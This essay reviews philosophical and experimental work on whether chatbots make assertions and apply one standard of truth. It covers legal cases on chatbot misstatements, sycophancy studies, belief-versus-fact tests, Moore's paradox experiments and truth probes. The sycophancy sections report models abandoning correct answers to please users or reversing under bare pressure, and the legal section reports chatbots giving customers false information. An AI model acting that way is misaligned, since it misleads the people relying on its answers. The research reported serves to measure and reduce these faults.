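An asserter has to understand what it says, and a system that has only processed text may seem unable to understand "red" or "feathery". Williams and Bayne reply that a blind person can partly understand "red" by knowing how it relates to other words. Understanding "infinity" or "gene" depends even less on the senses, and many chatbots now process images and sound as well as text.

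An asserter also needs attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" would need scare quotes, because our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Williams and Bayne answer that beliefs and intentions may come in degrees. They think models may have states somewhat like beliefs, and they cite research on states that may function partly like intentions. By intervening on one of these states, researchers can make a model start or interrupt a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating from English into Spanish, across a wide range of texts.

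The mentalizing objection comes from Paul Grice's account of communication. When the driver tells his sister that the bridge is closed, he intends her to believe it, to recognize that intention, and to believe it partly because she recognizes it. This requires some grasp of other minds. Williams and Bayne accept that tests from 2023 and 2024 found models' reasoning about mental states brittle. (Those tests are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.) They reply that children under three arguably lack these abilities too, and that even adults often communicate by cruder means.

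The last objection is that an asserter must stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that chatbots can't assert because they lack interests. Williams and Bayne accept the results behind this conclusion, but say that a system that meets two of the three conditions on sanction is part of the way to being an asserter.

Williams and Bayne call this in-between position *proto-assertion*. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, a limited sense of what her listener knows and only a rudimentary grasp of the rules. They compare her to an infant who can take a few unsteady steps but is not quite a walker. They claim that chatbots and toddlers both have some features of an asserter, or have them to a limited degree,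 but not that the two are alike in detail.

This does justice to the abilities involved, which plainly come in degrees, but it is less clear that assertion does. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part", whether it is an assertion, a bet or a promise. Someone with half a gambler's abilities still either owes the money or doesn't. In the same way, a user who relied on "The bridge is closed" wants to know whether anyone has to answer for it, and "partly" doesn't settle that. With a toddler we can put the question off, because she has parents and will grow up. She also has a life that can go well or badly but little idea of what a claim commits her to, whereas a chatbot handles the consequences of a claim quite well but may have nothing at stake.

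### The argument from respect

Two other philosophers deny that current models assert at all. One of them, Reto Gubelmann, argued in a 2024 paper that using language is acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms can have intentions. He concludes that a language model can't perform speech acts because it is a mechanism that depends on others for its purposes, though his title adds "(For Now)". Williams and Bayne object that such denials don't explain why chatbots *seem* to assert things.

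Almotahari relies on moral psychology instead. In a cooperative conversation, he says, each speaker has *discursive respect* for the other, a disposition to give the other's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. If one speaker wants to know whether the bridge is open, the other tries to get that right for her. This respect must be mutual, and if one person does their share to make the conversation succeed and the other doesn't, the other is "mooching". Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, and when she begins to explain, you say that you were only curious and walk off. You have wronged her slightly and shown that you don't know how conversation works.

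Almotahari argues that present language models don't make the kind of assertion he is interested in, which passes on knowledge through cooperation based on discursive respect. If a chatbot had discursive respect for you, he reasons, you would owe it the same respect, and closing the browser tab in the middle of its reply would at least call for an excuse. You don't need an excuse, so the chatbot has no such respect and can't be a cooperative speaker. If people learn things from these models, it may be in the way that monkeys learn from one another's reliable calls.

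Almotahari uses "assertion" more narrowly than most people do. He says that very young children don't assert in his sense either, though they do in the everyday sense. He adds that nobody can belong to a linguistic community without being able to speak cooperatively with its members. This would undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's case that a model's words refer, which depends on the model belonging to the community that uses the name "Peano". But someone might share a community's words, and defer to it about what they mean, without being able to speak cooperatively with its members.

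The step from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for us" is open to doubt. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because nobody can make them feel small. If so, the argument rests on the same premise as Butlin and Viebahn's, that chatbots have no interests. Perhaps fairness requires a return only to those who have something at stake. A system could then be thoroughly disposed to get things right for its users while they owed it nothing. Almotahari answers that a state which creates no obligation can't play the role of respect. But a listener seems able to learn from a speaker because the speaker is concerned to get things right, and it's hard to see what the listener's debt adds.

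He also cites the observation that training aims at plausible text without regard to truth, but that describes only pretraining.

Cappelen and Dever would say that these theories mistake features of human beings for features of assertion. They predicted in 2021 that anyone who checked the existing theories against machines would find them "parochial" and too anthropocentric, and could then abstract from the human details until the theories fitted machines too. They did not do this work. One of them doubts that assertion is a useful category. The other is sympathetic to the view that applying a predicate to something already commits the speaker to the predicate being true of it, which would leave nothing further to explain. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody still has to produce the revised theory and show that it is better than the old ones.

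The charge has some force against Gubelmann, since it isn't clear why an asserter has to be an organism. But the abstraction has to stop somewhere. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we should expect assertion to be whatever gives an audience the most knowledge, and without some further condition, that could count clocks as asserting things. Being answerable for what one says looks like a less parochial condition than being alive, since we routinely hold companies to their statements and they aren't organisms.

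### Who keeps the score?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no language model has answerability. On Brandom's account, speakers keep score on one another's commitments and entitlements. Fenoglio holds that between people and models, only the people keep score. In his view, people decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for what follows from it, and the output's standing depends entirely on what they do with it. He thinks this would remain true of much more capable models.

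Some chatbot behaviour seems to count against him. Suppose a user mentions crossing the bridge this morning and later says that it has been closed since yesterday. A chatbot might point out that both can't be right and ask which one the user stands by. If it then saw a photograph of traffic on the bridge, it might withdraw its own earlier claim that the bridge was closed, along with its advice to take the ferry, which depended on that claim. It would then have attributed two claims to the user, treated them as incompatible and updated its record of its own claims. If "models keep no score" means that they do none of these things, a system that did them reliably would refute it.

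Fenoglio uses a different criterion, which he calls "positional". Undertaking a commitment means occupying a place among people who can challenge and sanction you, and bearing the consequences when they withdraw your entitlement. No behaviour could show that a system occupies such a place, which he says is by design. He applies the same reasoning to experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some success, and concludes that even if the reports have the right causes, that doesn't make them commitments.

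This protects the claim from counterexamples but has a drawback, because we do use behaviour to decide who has standing. Adults begin to hold a child to her word as she learns to keep it, and they stop holding a patient to his when he becomes delirious. If people confer standing on one another, good scorekeeping could be a reason to confer it on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. Institutions have already done something similar for companies, which can make statements, withdraw them and be held liable for them.

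There is a simpler reason to think that a chatbot's retraction falls short of a person's. Once the driver learns that the bridge is open, he ought to correct himself to everyone he told. If a chatbot withdraws "The bridge is closed" in one conversation, the model doesn't change, and it may tell the next user who asks that the bridge is closed. It is also unclear whether the model, the product or the single conversation would have made the commitment. But engineers could narrow this gap, for instance by giving all the conversations a shared record of corrections. So this asymmetry, unlike Fenoglio's, depends on how people build the system.

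### Speaking for somebody else

If a chatbot isn't responsible for what it says, someone else may be. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013, comparing machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is the one making the request. On this view, a chatbot is a proxy, and the person or company behind it, if there is one, makes the assertions.

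Williams and Bayne object that usually no one asserts anything through a general-purpose chatbot. The father knew what his daughter would ask for, but no one at a company has seen the particular sentence that its chatbot outputs about a bridge, let alone decided to claim it. Green and Michel give a better example, a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. But this example covers only organizations that endorse all of a system's outputs in advance.

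Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty even there, by distinguishing two ways of speaking for someone. A person who reads out a prepared script is a mere conduit, whereas a spokesman who chooses his own words makes assertions himself about what his employer thinks, and people can sanction him if he gets that wrong. Chatbots compose their own sentences, so they don't seem to be conduits, but treating them as spokesmen again raises the questions about whether they can make assertions themselves.

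Mallory suggests that nobody asserts anything when a chatbot produces text. On this view, we treat the chatbot as a character who can talk, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, and the make-believe is useful because we can learn something about the machine from it. Williams and Bayne find this unsatisfying, because Mallory sees no deep difference in this respect between a chatbot and a calculator. Another problem is that people act on a chatbot's output in real situations, for example by changing their route, whereas a child wouldn't rely on the cardboard box in a real fire.

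Löhr thinks this leaves a gap. Someone who asserts something owes the truth to the particular person they are talking to. He imagines an assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is when it starts in Hong Kong. A friend who said that would owe the user an apology. The assistant can output "I apologize!", but it doesn't seem to be something we can hold to account, and no human being told the user anything. Löhr sees two ways out. We could say that chatbots don't really speak, but then we would have no words for what they do. Or we could broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them, which is the option he prefers.

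### What courts have done

Two early decisions suggest that the gap may be smaller than Löhr fears in some cases and quite real in others.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to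 pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Air Canada had in effect offered the tribunal Löhr's broader notion of responsibility, and the tribunal rejected it. The tribunal didn't need a new law, since negligent misrepresentation is an old ground of liability. The result resembles the proxy view, with the important difference that the airline hadn't endorsed the chatbot's answer, which contradicted its own policy. It was liable because it had put the chatbot in front of its customers. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on whether it did.

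A trial court in Georgia reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The output falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. Riehl soon established that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact about Walters, given ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and what Riehl already knew. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, or that he had suffered any harm for which he could recover damages.

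In this case, nobody had to answer for a false sentence. The finding about the reasonable reader slightly resembles Mallory's view, since it implies that the words only looked like a factual claim. But it concerns one well-informed reader and the warnings he saw, and the other findings would have defeated the lawsuit anyway. Löhr himself says there is no responsibility gap where someone has a proper excuse, and OpenAI's warnings might count as one.

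Neither decision binds other courts. Both depended on who had supplied the system, how much care they had taken and what a reader could reasonably believe, and neither required a ruling on whether a chatbot has beliefs or interests. By that reasoning, a county whose roads website had a chatbot would be in much the same position as Air Canada if the chatbot told drivers that an open bridge was closed.

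## Do models apply one standard whoever is speaking?

A speaker who follows a norm of truth holds everyone to it, including herself. Legal liability doesn't depend on this consistency, since a tribunal can make an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake without asking how the chatbot treats other people's claims. Researchers can test whether a language model is consistent by keeping a factual claim fixed, such as that a certain bridge was closed on Tuesday, and changing who makes it, who will read the answer or which language the question is in. These changes don't affect whether the claim is true, so none of them should by itself change the model's verdict.

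A model's verdict can still change with the speaker for good reasons. Sentences with "I" or "here" make different claims when different people use them, and there may be no single standard to apply to Anna's coffee. Evidence is a harder case, because a listener should be more confident that the bridge is closed if a road engineer says so than if a tourist does. Engineers are more often right about bridges. The listener's confidence changes with the speaker, but she is using one standard because she is estimating whether the same bridge is closed in both cases. A changed verdict counts against a model only if the strength of the speaker's word as evidence can't explain it.

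### Users, friends and textbooks

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion without any new reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured it in four recent commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). They repeated multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, adding a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C". The suggested option was always a wrong one that another model had found plausible. In other versions, the same wrong option was attributed to a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

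The models often switched to a wrong option when the user backed it, but they did so far more often when an expert or reference work backed it. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the professor's. A sensible listener who didn't know the answer would do much the same.

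The exception is that an unsupported opinion had more influence when it was the user's own than when the user attributed it to a friend, though neither person had any credentials. The difference may have a small basis in evidence, since a user who passes on a friend's answer without endorsing it could be hinting at doubt. Otherwise, the opinion seems to have been given extra weight just because it was the user's.

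Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were agreeing only to please the user. They told the models in some conversations that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. In both cases, the prompt said that the score depended on correctness alone. The user's false claim shifted the answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both cases. To check that the models could use information about the recipient, the researchers included a separate task in which the best choice depended on who received the response.

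So there is little sign that models give users one answer and graders another. But this doesn't rule out an effect of training for approval, because a model that learned to agree with users may keep the habit when no user is present.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) varied the user's wording instead. They gave 14 open-weight models (whose internal numbers anyone can download) about 42,000 factual questions, and phrased the user's opinion in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was right and least accurate when it was wrong. Larger models abandoned fewer correct answers but were no better at recovering from their own mistakes.

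Some of the differences are hard to justify as responses to evidence. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points depending on whether users claimed to be experts or admitted that they weren't, but it fell by 16 points when users reported a wrong answer from an unnamed expert. A listener might reasonably discount a stranger's claim to be an expert, but a stranger's report of what an expert said is just as hard to check.

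The largest effect came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 29 points to 28%. Seo and colleagues call this the strongest driver of sycophancy, but the wording also changes the question, so a model that answers "X" has correctly reported what the user said "we" think. When the user began with "We think" but asked "What do *you* think the answer is?", accuracy fell no more than it did with the unnamed expert. So at least 13 of the 29 points appeared only when the question asked what "we" think.

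Models can change their answers under pressure even when the user gives no reason and suggests no other answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which models reversed 46% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. People sometimes ask this because they have spotted a mistake, so it is reasonable for a model to check its answer, but a model that changes nearly half of its answers is treating the question as much stronger evidence than it is.

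### A model that gives way to nobody

A low sycophancy score can be misleading, because a model can get one by rarely changing its answer for anyone, as Opus 5 did in a further comparison by Shapira and colleagues. Half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on these the user or the source backed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The gap between the user and the trustworthy source was 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 points for Sonnet 5, so by this measure Sonnet 5, the more sycophantic model, distinguished more between them.

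A model with good grounds for its first answer should be hard to sway, whoever disagrees. But the same thing happened when Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models. Instructions that mentioned only the user reduced both sycophancy and the models' willingness to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models).

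They then looked for a common cause inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples in which a model gave way to a user, they picked out 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models gave way to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and textbooks. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. That overlap is substantial, but well below the 70–85% shared by two selections for sycophancy based on different samples.

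This suggests that sycophancy about facts is largely an ordinary readiness to take other people's word, with too much weight given to the user's. If so, a sycophantic model is closer to applying a standard unevenly than to having none. People also trust some speakers more than they should, but these experiments compare only models, so they don't measure how often people would have switched.

Another possibility is that the models treat any statement in the prompt as a cue and never treat any answer as mistaken. The experiment can't rule this out, because the models had to reply with a single letter, which doesn't show whether they would consider either claim mistaken.

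*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. After answering a question, a model receives a piece of evidence, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thinks. The wording of the evidence is the same in both cases, so a large difference in the model's responses would show how much they depend on the source. The design covers four small open-weight models.

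### What the user believes and what is so

In the sycophancy tests, a model went along with what the user believed when it should have said what was true. Models also make the opposite mistake of saying what is true when asked what the user believes. Suppose a user says "I believe that the bridge is closed" and then asks "Do I believe that the bridge is closed?" The right answer is yes, even if the bridge is open. That answer is true or false for everyone alike, but it depends on the user's belief rather than on the state of the bridge.

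In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. They used 13,000 questions based on 500 true sentences and 500 false ones, and their 2025 journal article gave results for 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the drop was 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

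Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true first-person beliefs but 64.4% of false ones, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models averaged 95% accuracy on other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% on the user's.

The newer models mostly separate what Mary believes from what is true, but they do so less reliably when the believer is the user. A system that couldn't make this distinction would fail for Mary too, so the models can make it but don't apply it equally to every believer.

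Ordinary conversation may explain part of this. People often say "I believe the bridge is closed" as a cautious way of claiming that it *is* closed, so "No, it's open" is a helpful reply. They seldom use "Mary believes that the bridge is closed" that way. But the user then asks directly what he believes, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the bridge is closed.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) provides good evidence for this explanation. It tested ten open-weight models on the same kind of question, with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims. The reversal makes sense if the models were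 checking facts, because someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken.

The models' written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When the models checked the claim in their reasoning, they gave the right answer for 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim then added instructions about fact-checking. The table shows the share of false beliefs, doubts and so on that the models correctly confirmed.

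| Expression | No extra instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe" and three similar expressions | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction repaired much of the failure, which it couldn't have done if the models had no grasp of the difference.

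Newer models weren't reliably better. Without extra instructions, Qwen 3.5 35B, from 2026, confirmed only 33% of false beliefs, while the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97%. With a prompt that forbade fact-checking, the Qwen model confirmed 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, and the journal article predates those in use in 2026. In these tests, a standard of truth seems to interfere with answering a question that isn't about whether the claim is true.

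### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd, although it could easily be true, since it might be raining without the speaker believing it. There is nothing absurd about her saying "It was raining, but I didn't believe it", or about somebody else saying that it is raining and she doesn't believe it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it. The speaker of Moore's sentence therefore presents herself as believing that it is raining, and then denies that she believes it.

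If that is right, the absurdity belongs to the act of asserting, and it should disappear when the speaker is only reading the words aloud. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this prediction to test Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They chose 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated. They then made three sentences from each statement by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". The models had to decide whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said each sentence.

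The models accepted the first kind of sentence most often, Moore's kind less often and the contradiction least. People rank them in the same order in a similar task. Only Haiku departed from this order, and only when it reasoned before answering. The models generally accepted new wordings of Moore's sentence no more often than the original, so they hadn't simply memorized that the original wording was bad.

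In the next test, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like the pupil who reads out "The bridge is closed", she hasn't claimed anything about the gate. The table shows how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin asserted it.

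| Robin's words | Gain with reasoning | Gain without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | 53 points | 40 points |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | 6 points | 15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | 10 points |

The models accepted the coherent sentence in the second row most often to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. The sentence about Robin's turn is a better control. It has the same form as Moore's sentence, but its first half isn't on the worksheet, so the classroom setting doesn't justify saying it. The large difference between this sentence and the one about the gate shows that the models' verdicts depend on what Robin is doing with the words.

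### The same model as speaker and listener

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these verdicts by thinking about what Robin is in a position to say. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was asserting, reading, teasing or misspeaking. For each situation a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. The two sets of ratings should be related:

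$$L(s \mid u) \;\propto\; P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

$S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in situation $s$ says $u$, and $P(s)$ is how common that situation is. $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability a listener should assign to $s$ after hearing $u$. A listener who follows this formula rules out any situation in which she thinks nobody would say $u$.

One of the situations resembles that of a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen inspection results showing that it is safe but is too afraid to believe them. A rule to assert only what one has good reason to accept would allow her to say that the skywalk is safe, while a rule to assert only what one believes would allow her to say that it isn't. The Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly fitted the rule about belief, while the K2 models fitted both rules equally well when they reasoned first.

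This may not conflict with the experiments in which people judged claims mainly by their justification, because those people said what a speaker *should* or was permitted to say, whereas the models rated what Robin was *likely* to say. A frightened woman on a skywalk will probably say that it isn't safe, whether or not she should. The ratings may accurately describe what sincere people say without implying any rule about what they should say.

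The published ratings show that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, distinguished truth from sincerity. In the skywalk type of situation, it gave the sentence that fits Robin's belief a 64% share of what she would say, but classified that sentence as false. This wasn't difficult, because the description stated the facts, but a system that treated whatever a speaker sincerely says as correct would have failed.

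The speaker and listener ratings often didn't match. Most models would not have Robin say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" in the skywalk case, but when they were given such a sentence as listeners, they treated that case as a possible explanation. Without reasoning, this mismatch occurred in 2% to 34% of the relevant situations, depending on the model family. With reasoning, it rose to between 27% and 58%.

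The scoring may exaggerate the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues ignored any speaker rating below a baseline, set between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose a model gives Moore's sentence a 3% share in the skywalk case and 1% in each of the other eleven situations. Every share is below the baseline, so the sentence counts as something Robin wouldn't say in any of them. But if the situations are equally common, a listener who applies the formula perfectly gives the skywalk case a probability of $3/14$, or 21%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the models did predict the sentence in some situations, such as reading aloud, and the listener would assign much of the probability to those.

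The models' written reasoning is further evidence that they rely on a remembered rule. When there was no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70% of their reasoning texts by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. In the skywalk case, where the sentence is acceptable on Zheng and colleagues' account, Haiku cited the rule every time and based about half of its verdicts on it. Zheng and colleagues warn that such texts may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

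They conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". The first half is hard to reconcile with the classroom test, where the verdict changed even though the sentence stayed the same. "Sincere assertion implies belief" is also a rule about what people do with sentences rather than a fact about a sentence, and somebody who has learned it from a book can still apply it correctly. The evidence does suggest that the models apply the rule inconsistently, but there are no human results for the speaker and listener ratings to show whether people are more consistent.

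Every question was about Robin, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models treat the rule as a requirement on themselves. If a chatbot outputs "It is raining" and then, when a user asks, outputs that it has no beliefs, it has produced both halves of Moore's sentence. If the first half was a claim, the chatbot has done what these models classed as odd when Robin did it. The experiment also leaves out the larger commercial models. It concerns sincerity more than truth, so a model could answer every question about Moore's sentence correctly and still defer to the user on whether it is raining.

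### The same fact in another language

A driver who asks about the bridge in Bulgarian should get the same answer as one who asks in English. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, collected 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study cases where the answers differ. They say that models trained mostly on English have a great deal of knowledge that they often fail to express reliably in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in four open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. The study sampled each answer repeatedly, because a model may give different answers even in one language, and still found that answers varied systematically with the language.

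It is surprisingly difficult to say how much inconsistency there is. A model that is always right is also always consistent, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, so better agreement may only reflect better accuracy. A model that makes the same mistake in two languages also agrees with itself. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore counts only the claims that a model judges correctly in English, and asks how many of those it also judges correctly in translation:

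$$\text{consistency} = 1 - P(\text{wrong in the other language} \mid \text{right in English})$$

This score is still hard to interpret without considering the model's accuracy. Suppose a model judges 80% of claims correctly in English and 80% in Bulgarian. If it is right about the same claims in both languages, its score is 100%. If its errors in the two languages are independent, the score is 80%, and if it never gets the same claim wrong in both, the score is 75%. So a score of 80% could mean that being right about a claim in English makes this model no more likely to be right about it in Bulgarian.

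Training can change accuracy and consistency separately. von Rad and colleagues found that training on correct answers improved accuracy the most on the kind of questions it covered, but another method improved consistency more. That method's gains didn't carry over when the models answered in their own words.

These failures look more like trouble with recall than like a separate standard for each language. A bilingual cook may have learned the name of a herb in only one language. If she discovers that she has told an English guest one thing and a Bulgarian guest another, she will think one of the answers was wrong. The measurements compare answers from separate conversations, so the model never gets both together. A fairer test of its standard would supply both answers and check whether the model treats them as conflicting. The same test on bilingual people would show how much inconsistency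 is normal.

### Stronger words than the evidence allows

Speakers should take care over how strongly they state a claim, as well as whether it is true. The driver who half-read a muddy sign had grounds to say "I think the bridge is closed" but not "The bridge is closed without question". The difference is a matter of warrant. A speaker who applied one standard to everyone would be as strict about her own wording as about other people's.

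Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts from four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. All the human texts predate ChatGPT. The models used groups of three parallel phrases nearly twice as often as the experts. They also used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without specifying what is uncertain or why. The models scored clearly higher than either human group on a combined measure of how far rhetoric exceeded signs of evidence.

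The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the score counts features of style and doesn't establish that any particular claim went beyond its evidence. The prompts also told the models, but not the human writers, to take a clear position and to engage honestly with uncertainty. Those instructions alone could explain some of the models' decorative hesitation.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) explains why a model's wording might be too strong even if its internal estimates are good. Suppose a model gives 50 answers, each with an estimated 70% chance of being right, and 35 are right. The estimates are accurate, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", a user who takes the words at face value is wrong 30% of the time without warning. DeVilling attributes this to training on human preferences. He also claims that this training makes models indifferent to truth, which seems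 too strong where developers also reward correct answers.

Confident wording affects models as readers too. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, a user who claimed to be "very sure" swayed the models more than one who was "not very sure". That is reasonable if confident people are right more often, but a user can type "very sure" without better evidence. An experimenter could test whether a model applies the same standard to its own claims as to other people's by showing it an overconfident paragraph and the thin evidence behind it. The experimenter would attribute the paragraph to the user in one conversation and to the model in another. If the model applied one standard, its corrections would be the same both times.

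## Do models represent how things are, and would that be understanding?

A model could give every speaker the same verdict on a bridge without any internal state that represents the bridge, since learned patterns of wording might be enough to produce the verdict. Researchers can look for such a state in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. But they first need a criterion for when a pattern of activations represents how things are.

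Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that representing how things are requires little. An objective representation stands for how things are, apart from how they appear, and can be wrong about it. Burge thinks many animals, including some insects and spiders, have such states in perception, although they have no language and no idea of error. These animals have *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to perceive a property as the same while the stimulation of the senses changes.

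Size constancy is an example. When a lorry drives away across a bridge, its image in an observer's eye shrinks to half its height each time the distance doubles, but the lorry doesn't seem to shrink. For small angles,

$$\text{size} \approx \text{distance} \times \text{angle}$$

The observer's visual system combines the angle with cues about distance to estimate roughly the same size throughout. If fog makes the lorry seem farther away than it is, the lorry will also look too big. The image in her eye is exactly what a lorry at its actual distance should produce, so her mistake is about the lorry, not the light. By contrast, the response of a microbe that swims towards brightness depends only on the light at its surface, and Burge would say that the microbe registers this light without representing anything beyond it.

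Donald Davidson required much more, since he allowed thoughts only to creatures that communicate and grasp the idea of error. On this view, as Briscoe explains, a creature can't have any one of the concepts of truth, error and belief without the others. Burge replies that this confuses representing something objectively with being able to think about what makes a representation objective. A toddler can be wrong about how far away a ball is long before she can wonder whether she is wrong. Burge's point seems right about perception, but it doesn't settle what belief requires, and claims usually express beliefs.

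A model that processes only text can receive the same fact in different wordings, much as a person can see the same lorry from different positions. The closest thing to constancy in the model would be an internal state that correlates with the truth of a sentence however it is phrased. This is only an analogy, because Burge wrote about senses that objects affect directly, whereas a bridge affects the model only through what someone has written about it.

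### How a truth probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and in one model with 8 billion parameters, each layer gives 4,096 numbers for the full stop. These numbers place the sentence at a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If $h$ is that point and $\mu$ is the average for the training sentences, the probe computes

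$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the 4,096 weights in $w$ until true sentences tend to score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. We can picture $w$ as an arrow through the space, where sentences further along the arrow score higher. Researchers call this arrow a *truth direction*.

Success on the training sentences means little. Poulis and colleagues trained this probe on 1,116 sentences, and a classifier with 4,096 weights could probably sort that many points correctly even if their labels were random. So researchers test a probe on sentences outside its training set, preferably on a new topic.

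Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions can pass such tests. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that used only the wording of the sentences. Both learned from sentences comparing the size of two numbers, and were then tested on telling right Spanish–English translations from wrong ones. The wording classifier got 49% right, no better than guessing, while the probes got 97% on both a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the activations must carry something that true sentences on both topics share.

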